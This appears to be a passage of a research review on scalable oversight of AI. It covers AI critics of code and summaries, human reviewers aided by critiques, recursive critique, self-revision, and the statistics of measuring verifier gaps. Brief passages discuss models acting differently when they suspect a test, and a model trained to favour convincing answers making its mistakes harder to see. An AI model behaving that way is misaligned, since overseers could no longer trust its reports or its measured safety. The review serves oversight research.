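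Peisakhovsky and colleagues then asked four large models to list every error in a summary. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an F1 score of 0.67. Counting a summary as flawed if the model listed any errors also gave better verdicts than asking for a verdict directly. This may not show an advantage for critiques, because asking for a list may simply have made the models more likely to object. About 80% of the summaries contained errors, so a model that rejected every summary would have had an F1 score of 0.89 for its verdicts.

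The errors the models missed most often were true statements that the source did not support. One summary says a Japanese spacecraft landed on Ryugu, but the article mentions only "an asteroid". When annotators replaced such details with false ones, the models caught 88% of the errors. Facts a model has learned about the world can thus interfere when it checks a summary against its source. Larger models have learned more facts, so this weakness may not shrink with scale.

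Omissions are a different problem, because there is nothing in the summary to point to. *OmitEHR* (Lin and Welch, 2026) reports that evaluations find omissions are the most common failure when models summarize patient records. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models were poor at noticing what was missing from a text, but did much better when a placeholder marked the gap. Models do complain about omissions, even when told to look only for false statements, but it is difficult to work out which missing details matter.

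*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) tests indirectly whether a summary includes a given fact. It changes the fact in the source and measures how much the summary's probability under a model falls. The drop should be larger if the summary includes the fact. Across four open models, this method distinguished summaries that included a fact from those that omitted it with a score of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing. But someone has to choose which fact to test. Lin and Welch address that part of the problem by learning from doctors' past summaries what doctors consider worth including.

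A judge model's internal activity can also contain more information about quality than its score does. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two 27-billion-parameter models rate news summaries on four qualities. They also trained simple classifiers to predict experts' ratings from the models' internal activity just before each score. In seven of eight cases, the classifiers agreed with the experts better than the models' own scores did. The difference was largest for fluency, where the models' scores agreed with the experts less than chance would (−0.42 and −0.11) but the classifiers reached 0.56 and 0.60.

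The instructions may have caused part of that difference. They told the models to look for formatting problems, and all the summaries were in lower case. The classifiers had also learned from expert ratings, but they still did better after the researchers fitted the models' scores to those ratings. An inaccurate score may therefore reflect how a model turns its assessment into a number, as well as how much it noticed.

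### Critiques of photographs

There may be no agreed list of flaws against which to check a critique of aesthetic work. Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, used 1,227 photographs posted on Reddit for feedback, each with three critiques by other users. They asked GPT-5.5 and eight open models with 7 to 397 billion parameters to critique the same photographs.

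Large and small models wrote critiques in much the same style. People commented on fewer aspects of a photo than the models did. They mentioned composition in 48% of their critiques and mood in 11%, while every model mentioned composition in at least 97% and mood in at least 61%. The keyword search behind these figures missed some of what people wrote in plainer language, so the true difference is smaller. Even when the models were told to write 30 to 60 words, about the length of a human critique, they still mentioned more aspects than people did. A photographer who reads comments on everything may not learn what most needs fixing.

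The larger models were better in other ways. When the researchers supplied only the photograph's title and description, the small models' critiques resembled the human ones about as much as before. The resemblance fell more for the large models GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6, so they had apparently made more use of the picture. Larger models also answered the photographer's question and named the defect, while smaller ones tended to go through a fixed list and excuse likely flaws as deliberate choices.

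Four models judged whether a model's critique or a person's was more useful. One of the four was GPT-5.5, which also judged its own critiques. On average, the judges preferred GPT-5.5's critique to the human one in 94% of pairs, and that of Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the smallest models, in 34%. All four ranked the large models above the small ones, but the share of pairs in which they preferred InternVL3-8B's critique to the human one ranged from 9% to 81%, depending on the judge. This is reasonable evidence that critiques improved with scale, but much weaker evidence about how the small models compare with people. Two human annotators rated how similar the critiques were, but not how useful, and their agreement was moderate (0.43).

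### Ease of checking, exposure and practice

The gap between generating and judging answers does not seem to depend mainly on how easy a subject is to check. Most small models could not use their own verdicts to improve at sudoku, which is easy to check, while Motwani and colleagues used a model's own judgement to improve its stories, which are hard to check.

How easily answers could be checked did affect how Motwani and colleagues had to ask the judge to evaluate them. When the judge scored each story separately instead of comparing stories in pairs, the trained model's win rate over the original fell from 73.9% to 55.7%. On health questions, the same change reduced the improvement only from 14.6% to 13.4%. The researchers point out that whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects is fairly definite, whereas whether a story has a clear plot is a matter of degree.

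Training can make models much better judges even without an answer key. In *LitBench* (2025), small models trained on pairs of stories from a Reddit writing forum judged stories better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without such training. Training these judges to write out their reasoning first made them worse, though written reasoning had helped verifiers in mathematics. Training may therefore improve verdicts on stories without producing critiques that a writer could use.

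Training that changes how a model writes does not necessarily change how it judges writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training made a model's stories more predictable but barely changed how strongly it favored predictable writing as a judge.

For facts, exposure to them seems to matter more than practice at checking them. The models that learned about Hoibalbali never saw a verification question during training. Among the real facts, share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers are all easy to check against a record, but the models did best on the kinds people write about most.

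Overall, a model's exposure and training explain its verdicts better than how checkable the subject is in principle. Checkability matters more when a person has to confirm a critique. Anyone with the article can see that it doesn't name the asteroid, but two careful readers may never agree on whether a story's ending is weak.

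## Whether critiques help the people and models that receive them

The gaps measure a critic's ability, but oversight depends on how the recipient uses the critique. A reviewer may overlook a correct objection or accept a false one. A model revising its own answer may ignore the critique, or follow it and replace something correct with an error.

### Finding more flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues (2022) asked labelers to write as many critiques as they could of summaries of long passages. Some labelers also saw up to eight critiques by the best model and could adopt any of them with a click. With this help, they found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but labelers found more major and critical ones too. Labelers who saw the critiques also rated the model's summaries lower, at 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

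Labelers edited only 15% of the model's critiques they adopted, so they might have been approving whatever the model wrote. To test this, the researchers used summaries whose writers had deliberately hidden a flaw and recorded what it was. Labelers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time when they saw the model's critiques and 27% of the time when they didn't. The summary writers judged 71% of the critiques labelers gave with this help to be valid, compared with 73% of those given without it, so the labelers had not become noticeably less careful.

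They submitted more false critiques, but only because they wrote more critiques overall. Valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, so at those rates invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. More than half of the hidden flaws still went unnoticed. The researchers had first tried helping people compare answers, but found that task harder to work with. Their results therefore show that critiques help people notice flaws, but the trial didn't test whether critiques help people choose the better answer.

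### Real bugs and invented ones

McAleese and colleagues built CriticGPT, a model that critiques code. It caught many more planted bugs than paid reviewers did, even though the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code. The researchers think this is mainly because people working alone made fewer comments.

In *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI tested people and its critic, CriticGPT, together by giving reviewers a form that CriticGPT had already filled in. Reviewers often deleted its comments and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were much more complete than those people wrote alone, and had fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's. They were no more complete than CriticGPT's, so people contributed mainly by filtering. The paper reports that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without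 it 60% of the time, which is a modest advantage, since 50% would mean that the help made no difference.

A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing one by its predicted quality plus a bonus for each passage it commented on. They did not know which balance was best for training, because finding out would have required a separate training run for each setting.

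Invented flaws also become a bigger problem as answers improve. Suppose a critic names the flaw in 80% of flawed answers and invents one in 20% of sound answers. If half of 1,000 answers are flawed, it names 400 real flaws and invents 100. If only 5% are flawed, it names 40 and invents 190. As generators improve, a reviewer with the same critic therefore spends more time on false objections and may stop taking any objection seriously. False objections waste little time if the reviewer can test them by running the program, but much more if refuting them takes as much expertise as judging the answer.

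McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so some of the difference may come from this selection. Some may also come from reviewers accepting false criticisms.

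The researchers assume that catching more bugs will lead to better models, but they did not test this by training a model on the assisted ratings. They warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones, which could make the trained model worse.

### Reviewers who know less than the model

*Confirmation Bias* tested 192 people on law, medicine and Lojban grammar questions that most of them had little chance of answering alone. Participants could question a model that they knew was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but the model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer.

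Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them less inclined to adopt the model's answer and more accurate when that answer was wrong, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy overall. In a second experiment, people researched the model's claims online and became more confident in its answers, even the wrong ones.

These participants questioned the model rather than reading critiques, but people can also trust a critique too much. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who receives a persuasive explanation may always defer to the assistant. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this with people checking facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual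 people.

People were still better on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident. Their majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Leaving only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers then tried ten kinds of assistance. When people saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. When they saw only search results and quoted evidence, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

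This is one of the few trials in which people improved on an AI that was better than they were. It suggests that an overseer may gain more from the evidence behind a critique than from the critic's conclusion. As the raters gained practice, however, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading kinds of assistance did harm. More careful human raters had also supplied the answer key, so the task was not beyond people in general.

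Experts may have the opposite problem and make little use of good critiques. In a survey at the AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence, participants rated AI-written reviews of papers above human ones on six of nine criteria, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). But most reviewers said the AI reviews had not changed their evaluation. They may have ignored useful points or already noticed the important ones.

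Sharing a critique could also make reviewers less independent. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who rated a paper based on the same AI critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to establish an effect, and even if there is one, closer agreement would not mean the ratings were more accurate.

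### Critiques of critiques

If an answer is too hard for a person to judge, a critique of it may be easier to judge, and a critique of that critique easier still. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 32 graduates and sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some participants answered the questions. Others wrote critiques in which they compared two answers to a question and gave their own. A third group read two answers and two of these critiques before answering.

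The table shows the share of questions answered correctly. The methods in the last three columns each take about as much total effort as writing five answers.

| Questions | One answer | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
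| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

Critiques of critiques beat single answers by 12 to 24 points, but most of this gain comes from combining several people's work. Their advantage over a vote among ordinary critiques is 0 to 4 points, at most about three questions out of 64. Adding another level of critique raised accuracy again on the two question sets where the researchers tried it, but by a similarly small number of questions.

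The participants then judged a model's work on harder questions. On their own, they answered 43.8% of the mathematics questions correctly, while Qwen2.5-72B answered 63.3% correctly. Their accuracy rose to 68.8% after they read two of the model's answers and to 70.3% when they also read its critiques of those answers, but fell to 65.6% with a further level of critiques. On a difficult English test, their accuracy in the same three conditions was 67.2%, 64.1% and 71.9%. People clearly benefited from the model's answers, but the results show no consistent benefit from its critiques.

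Wen, Lou and colleagues left out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. On the remaining questions, its answers sometimes disagreed with one another, which could warn a reader that something was wrong. Readers get no such warning when a model makes the same mistake every time, so the trial did not test what may be the hardest case for an overseer.

Models gained little from critiquing critiques. Qwen2.5-14B ended with the right answer 55.5% of the time when it read one right and one wrong answer, but only 1.1% of the time when both were wrong.

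### Models that revise their answers

In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) had one model write an answer, a second critique it and a third revise it, varying the size of one model at a time. The table shows the difference between the best and worst results when the critic or the reviser ranged from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters and the other two models stayed at 32 billion.

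| Task | Varying the critic | Varying the reviser |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling meetings | 9.0 points | 32.0 points |
| Summarizing news | 8.0 points | 23.4 points |
| Logic puzzles | 3.9 points | 13.4 points |
| Speeding up programs | 4.0 points | 50.0 points |

Even the smallest critic improved results on these tasks by an average of 5 to 11 points compared with revising without a critique. In one example, a schedule gave a 75-minute meeting only 60 minutes and placed another partly outside the person's free time. The small critic noticed the first problem and the large critic noticed both. In scheduling, the choice of critic made almost as much difference as having the smallest critic rather than none, so Yang, Harris and colleagues' conclusion that results are largely insensitive to the critic's size is too strong for that task.

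The reviser's size mattered much more. In 12 of 30 combinations of task and reviser size, the revised answers were worse than the originals. The researchers examined 50 cases in which a 0.6-billion-parameter reviser made an answer worse. In 41, the reviser changed parts that were already right, though the critique was not misleading. In the other nine, it followed bad advice that the 32-billion-parameter reviser ignored.

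A better critique can also be harder to act on. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026), models revised pieces of writing in response to critiques. For a martial-arts story, an 8-billion-parameter critic suggested adding a rival and giving the mentor a larger role, and the reviser made most of these changes. A 32-billion-parameter critic proposed reworking the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the dialogue together. Another model rated the larger critic's critique higher (9.0 out of 10 against 8.3), but the reviser carried out only scattered parts of it.

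On average, the larger critic's advice was rated better, but the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 revisers followed it less. The drop was only about 0.2 on a 10-point scale, and the revised texts still improved slightly more. The other three revisers in the comparison followed the larger critic's advice about as well or slightly better. This is an obstacle for some small revisers, but it doesn't show that better critiques generally help less.

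### Whether the reviser already knew the answer

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result for weak overseers. Qwen3-8B solved 43 of 60 competition mathematics problems (71.7%) on its first attempt. It solved 45 (75.0%) after revising its answers with critiques from Qwen3-1.7B, which solved only 40% of the problems itself. A gain of two problems could easily be chance, and the researchers did not test how much Qwen3-8B would have gained by revising without a critique.

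Much of their larger gain, on a test of following detailed instructions, seems to have come simply from taking a second look at the answer. With 16 attempts per question, at least one answer was right for 77.8% of questions without revision and 90.8% with it. The researchers then reused a single critique for all the attempts at a question. With a randomly chosen critique, the result was 88.5%. With one that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where such a critique existed, it was 88.0%, which keeps about four fifths of the gain.

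On difficult science questions, by contrast, bad critiques eliminated the gain, so the content of the critiques mattered. But counting a multiple-choice question as solved if any of 16 attempts is correct is a generous measure, because a critique can raise the score just by making the model try a different option.

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues provide the controls missing from this experiment. They kept the writing tasks, first drafts and reviser the same and changed only the feedback. The drafts scored 72.3 on average.

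| Feedback | Improvement in score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| General advice, the same for every draft | 1.01 |
| The trained critic's critique of a different draft | 0.55 |
| A critique by gpt-oss-120b | 1.49 |
| A critique by an 8B critic trained for this reviser | 2.78 |

With no critique, the reviser still achieved about two thirds of the improvement it made with gpt-oss-120b's critiques, but only about a third of the improvement it made with the trained critic's. Most of the trained critic's benefit therefore came from feedback specific to the draft. This is good evidence that a small critic can give a reviser useful feedback, but because gpt-oss-120b supplied the training rewards, it doesn't show that a weak overseer could train such a critic alone.

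A critique may also help by prompting a model to use knowledge it already has. A weak overseer could then get better answers than it could produce itself, but this works only if the model has the knowledge and uses it when challenged. The large reviser in Yang, Harris and colleagues' study could disregard bad advice, and a model with that ability could also disregard a valid objection. If its training had rewarded convincing answers over correct ones, it might respond by making the same mistake harder to see.

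The overseer also has to decide whether to accept each revised answer, and a better average score is not enough to decide this for any particular answer. Jin, Li and colleagues' method for training the strong model on weak critiques has the same limitation, because it keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct according to an answer key.

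## Errors of measurement and of design

Many of the trends described so far are changes of a few percentage points. Song and colleagues, for example, measured gaps of between 1.7 and 2.5 points for Qwen-1.5 models with 4 billion or more parameters. Changes of that size can arise by chance in a small test, or from a flawed design in a test of any size.

### How noisy a gap is

The standard error of a score is the typical size of its chance error. For a model that answers n questions and gets a share p right, it is √[p(1 − p)/n], or 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 questions at 50% accuracy. A gap is the difference between two such scores. If their chance errors are independent, the squares of their standard errors add, so the gap has a standard error of 2.2 points. By the same rule, the change in the gap between two models has a standard error of 3.2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends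 about two standard errors each way, so this test could not distinguish a 6-point change in the gap from no change.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends subtracting two models' scores question by question when both models answer the same questions. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another, so subtracting cancels part of the chance error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models this way. The difference between two similarly accurate models usually had about the same standard error as one model's score. At 50% accuracy, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.5 per question.

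Some of this noise comes from the choice of questions, and some from models answering the same question differently each time. Wang found that the variation in answers usually contributes more, and researchers can reduce it by averaging the scores of several answers to each question. On 164 programming problems, two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 percentage points to be told apart if their scores are treated as unrelated. Comparing the models question by question and averaging over several answers reduces this to 2 to 4 points. The spread of scores from repeated runs on the same questions does not include the noise from the choice of questions.

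Related questions also add less information than unrelated ones. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Several summaries of one article or several proofs of one theorem raise the same problem. Saunders and colleagues accounted for it in some of their error bars by resampling whole passages.

Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers less varied, because this can change the score itself. It would be especially harmful when measuring the gap, because if a model always gives the same answer, a verifier has nothing to choose between and the gap is zero.

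AI graders add their own measurement error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) counts the choice of grader model and the wording of its prompt as sources of error. In tests on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. Grading more answers with the same model and prompt does not remove this error.

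### How many questions a trend takes

The following calculations are original and use Miller's sample-size formula. Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point change in the gap between two models, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If each model's per-question gap has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the models answer different questions, each model needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5² + 0.5²) / 0.03² ≈ 4,400 questions.

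This is more than three times the size of the GSM8K test. With that test's 1,320 questions, the researcher could detect changes of 5.5 points or more with the same reliability. With 200 questions, the smallest detectable change is 14 points. If both models answer the same questions and their per-question gaps have a correlation of 0.5, about 2,200 questions are enough.

A standard deviation of 0.5 is realistic when a verifier picks one of two answers and the researcher subtracts the first answer's score from the score of the chosen one. In the two-answer calculation above, with p = 0.5 and a = 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.48. Subtracting the average score of both answers instead gives the same gap on average but lowers the standard deviation to 0.32. About 1,800 questions per model are then enough, even if the models answer different questions. Song and colleagues drew 128 answers to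 each question, so their gap estimates should be considerably more precise than those in these examples.

Showing that a gap is flat takes slightly more data than detecting a change. A change that is not statistically significant may only mean that the test was too small, as with the CD gap in 2022. To claim "no trend", a researcher has to decide in advance what range of changes counts as none, then show that the confidence interval lies within that range. For a range of 3 points either way and a standard deviation of 0.5, this takes about 4,800 questions per model.

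### Correlations over eleven models

When a study correlates two abilities across models, its precision depends mainly on the number of models, however many questions each one answers. Kong and colleagues compared how 11 models ranked as authors and as graders of proofs. Fisher's approximation gives a rough confidence interval for such a correlation r. It converts r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)],

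which has a standard error of 1/√(11 − 3), or 0.35. Going 1.96 standard errors each way and converting back gives the intervals below, which are also original calculations.

| Skill at writing proofs compared with | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Overall checking (balanced F1) | 0.214 | −0.44 to 0.72 |
| Error detection, counting reasons | 0.784 | 0.35 to 0.94 |
| Acceptance of sound proofs | −0.492 | −0.84 to 0.15 |

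The data support a link between writing proofs and detecting errors, but they provide very little evidence about overall checking. Kong and colleagues conclude that writing skill is only weakly associated with overall checking, but the true correlation could be anywhere from moderately negative to strongly positive. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the approximation is less accurate for rankings and because GPT-5.5 appears twice, at different reasoning settings.

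Detecting a true correlation of 0.214 with 80% reliability would take about 170 models. Comparing sizes within a family is more practical.

### Thresholds and the share of correct answers

A larger sample does not correct a design that favors one result. The wording of a prompt can change how readily a verifier rejects answers. Naik and colleagues tested a prompt that demanded strict, step-by-step grading. Most models then accepted almost no flawed proofs, but they also rejected many sound ones, and the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 fell by as much as 27.3%. Strict prompts therefore exaggerate a verifier's ability to detect errors, and lenient ones exaggerate its ability to recognize correct answers. Researchers can avoid the problem by having verifiers choose between two answers, which requires no threshold. Where they need a threshold, they should set it on separate questions. Song and colleagues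 reported results at the thresholds that worked best, which biases the gaps upward. Most models shared the same best thresholds, however, so the effect on the trend is probably small.

Changes in the share of correct answers can also create a trend, because a verifier that accepts everything seems to improve whenever the generator does. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score for always giving the more likely verdict, but that can bias the trend downward. For example, a verifier that accepts 80% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones gets a corrected score of +30 points when half of the answers are right and −10 when 90% are, although its skill is the same. It is better to test verifiers on equal numbers of right and wrong answers to each question and report separately how often they accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

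Refusals can also widen a gap. The GPT 5.4 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes refused to supply a fact, but none of the models refused to judge one. If refusals count as wrong answers, a model that refuses more often has a larger gap than an equally knowledgeable model that refuses less, so researchers should report refusals separately.

### Choosing the flaws

Planted flaws that are easier to spot than natural ones make models look better at detecting errors. Davidson and colleagues asked models whether a given song had held a given position in the American charts in a given week. Models rejected false statements less often when the song had held that position a week earlier or later than when it was a random song from the top ten. The choice of false statements can therefore change a verifier's score considerably.

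Planted flaws also tend to make trends look too favorable. If every verifier gets the same flaws, the scores measure how verifiers improve but not how much subtler the errors of new generators become. Using each generator's natural errors avoids this problem, but graders have to find them, and answers whose errors they miss count as correct. A study should use natural errors for its main results and add planted ones, from obvious to subtle, to estimate how many errors its graders miss.

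Another bias arises when a model is tested on items it helped choose, as happened in Kong and colleagues' study. If a benchmark keeps only the wrong answers that an older verifier accepted, that verifier will detect none of the errors. A newer verifier that is no better overall but makes different mistakes will detect some of them and appear better. Researchers should use models they are not testing to choose the items, or include a random sample of unfiltered items.

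### Graders and the people who check critiques

An imperfect grader makes differences in accuracy look smaller. If an AI grader passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, each point of true accuracy adds only 0.7 points to the measured score, so a true gap of 10 points looks like 7. If the grader passes 40% of a stronger generator's wrong answers, the same gap looks like 5, so a gap that stays constant as generators get stronger appears to shrink. When the verifier and the grader share blind spots, the gap looks too large, because the wrong answers that the verifier keeps are the ones the grader is most likely to pass.

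*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes having people grade a sample of the answers that the LLM judge graded, so that researchers can estimate how often the judge fails right answers and how often it passes wrong ones, then correct the scores. These error rates may differ between the models that wrote the answers, so *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against using one correction for all models without a justification. It recommends reporting J, the share of right answers that the judge passes minus the share of wrong answers that it passes, and how much J differs between the models. When two models are nearly tied, even a small bias left after the correction can put the wrong one ahead.

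The check on critiques creates a different bias, because it lets a model submit guesses and discards the wrong ones. Suppose each critique of a wrong answer has a 20% chance of naming a real error. If the model submits eight independent critiques, at least one succeeds for 83% of wrong answers. Checking against an answer key rejects every critique of a right answer. Now suppose the model must choose between a right and a wrong answer, and it rejects the one with a successful critique or chooses at random if there is none. It will choose correctly 92% of the time, even if it cannot tell its good critiques from its bad ones.

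This lowers the CD gap. The advantage should also shrink as models grow, which could make a flat CD gap appear to rise. A study can measure the effect by also calculating C from the model's own ratings of its critiques. Saunders and colleagues did this for summaries, and the result seemed about as good as with human ratings, though the data were noisy. They did not try it on the tasks where the CD gap was negative.

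### Computation, test awareness and terminology

When computation is unequal, the comparison usually favors critiques, because they take longer to write than a one-word verdict. Researchers should give answers, verdicts and critiques the same token limit and repeat the comparison at several limits.

More reasoning can also make a verifier more or less likely to accept answers, depending on the model. Davidson and colleagues had models judge facts at low and medium reasoning effort.

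| Model | True statements accepted (low → medium) | False statements rejected (low → medium) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 82% → 90% | 64% → 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 78% → 63% | 56% → 63% |

With more reasoning, GPT 5.4 improved by about 2 points overall and Gemini got worse by about 4. A study that measured only error detection would find the reverse, with GPT 5.4 slightly worse and Gemini better.

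Models may also base their answers on guesses about how researchers built the test. Davidson and colleagues reproduce two responses about old lottery numbers. One accepts the numbers because statements in such prompts often match the official record, and the other suspects "a fabricated test". Such guesses can raise or lower a model's score even if it knows nothing about the lottery. This bias is more worrying in tests of whether a model reports its own flaws, because a model that is more forthcoming when it suspects a test will make oversight look better than it is. Researchers can make test items resemble ordinary requests and compare the responses that mention a test with those that do not.

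Differences in terminology can reverse the apparent meaning of a result. Kong and colleagues use "false negative" for a sound proof that the grader rejects, while Naik and colleagues use it for a flawed proof that the grader accepts. Naik and colleagues found more false negatives in small models, which means that small models are too lenient. A reader who used Kong and colleagues' definition would think they are too strict.

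F1 scores also depend on which verdict counts as positive. When most answers are flawed, a verifier that rejects everything gets a high F1 score for finding flawed answers but 0 for finding sound ones. The terms "acceptance rate" and "error-detection rate" make clear which verdict is being measured.

### A study that could detect a trend

The following design is an original proposal that combines these remedies.

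| Part of the study | Specification |
|---|---|
| Models | Three families with five sizes each and similar training within a family, plus two generations of a leading commercial model |
| Tasks | Proofs, programs and summaries of long documents, difficult enough that even the best models often fail |
| Questions | 2,400 per task, the same for all models, chosen without using the tested models |
| Answers | Eight per question from each model, divided into four pairs |
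| Verdicts and critiques | Every model checks its own answers and a fixed archive of answers by all the models, with equal token limits |
| Graders of proofs | An AI grader, with people also grading 400 right and 400 wrong answers per generator |
| Graders of programs | Strong tests, with failing inputs as critiques |
| Graders of summaries | Three people per comparison, for six of the models |

By the calculations above, if the standard deviation is about 0.32, 2,400 questions are enough to detect a 3-point change in the gap or to show that any change is smaller than that. A pilot with a few hundred questions should check the standard deviation first. Each summary needs three graders because, at the 75% agreement seen in 2022, a single grader's mistakes would shrink every measured difference by about 30%, and the study would need twice as many questions. Using the majority grade of three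 graders reduces the shrinkage to about 12% if their mistakes are independent.

The human work is substantial but feasible. For summaries, people would judge 28,800 critiques for six models, with one critique of each answer in one pair per question. Saunders and colleagues collected 42,000 judgements of critiques for their main task alone. Grading the proofs would take more expertise, and there would be 800 proofs for each of 17 generators. If there were too few experts, they would have to grade proofs for only some of the generators.

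The main result should be how often a model picks the right answer from a pair with one right and one wrong answer, because this doesn't automatically change with the generator's accuracy. If difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial, about a third of pairs are of this kind. One pair per question then gives 800 usable pairs per model, enough to detect a change of about 6 points. Four times as many independent pairs would halve the smallest detectable change. Using all four pairs per question would reduce it by less, because pairs from the same question are correlated.

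The researchers should specify in advance this comparison between the smallest and largest model in each family. Comparing all 17 models with one another would involve 136 pairs, about seven of which would appear significant by chance even if the models did not differ. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for the number of comparisons.

The study should also test its own method. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an approach that, among other things, compares two samples of the same model, which should show no difference, and introduces known effects that the method should detect. Here, the researchers could introduce a known effect by reversing 10% of a verifier's choices at random. If the verifier was right 80% of the time, this would lower its success rate to 74%. That drop of 6 percentage points is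 about the smallest change that the study should detect.

The report of the results should include:

- G, D and C, with C calculated both from human or answer-key checks and from the model's own ratings of its critiques
- the share of pairs with one right and one wrong answer, and how often verdicts and critiques pick the right one
- acceptance and error-detection rates for every pairing of generator and verifier
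- J for each grader and generator
- confidence intervals that allow for related questions and grader error
- tokens used, refusals, and the share of responses that mention a test

The archive makes it possible to distinguish changes in models' judgement from changes in how hard their errors are to detect. If larger models do better on the archive but equally well on their own answers, their judgement is improving about as fast as their errors are becoming harder to detect. If they do better on the archive but worse on their own answers, their judgement is improving too slowly to keep up with their errors.
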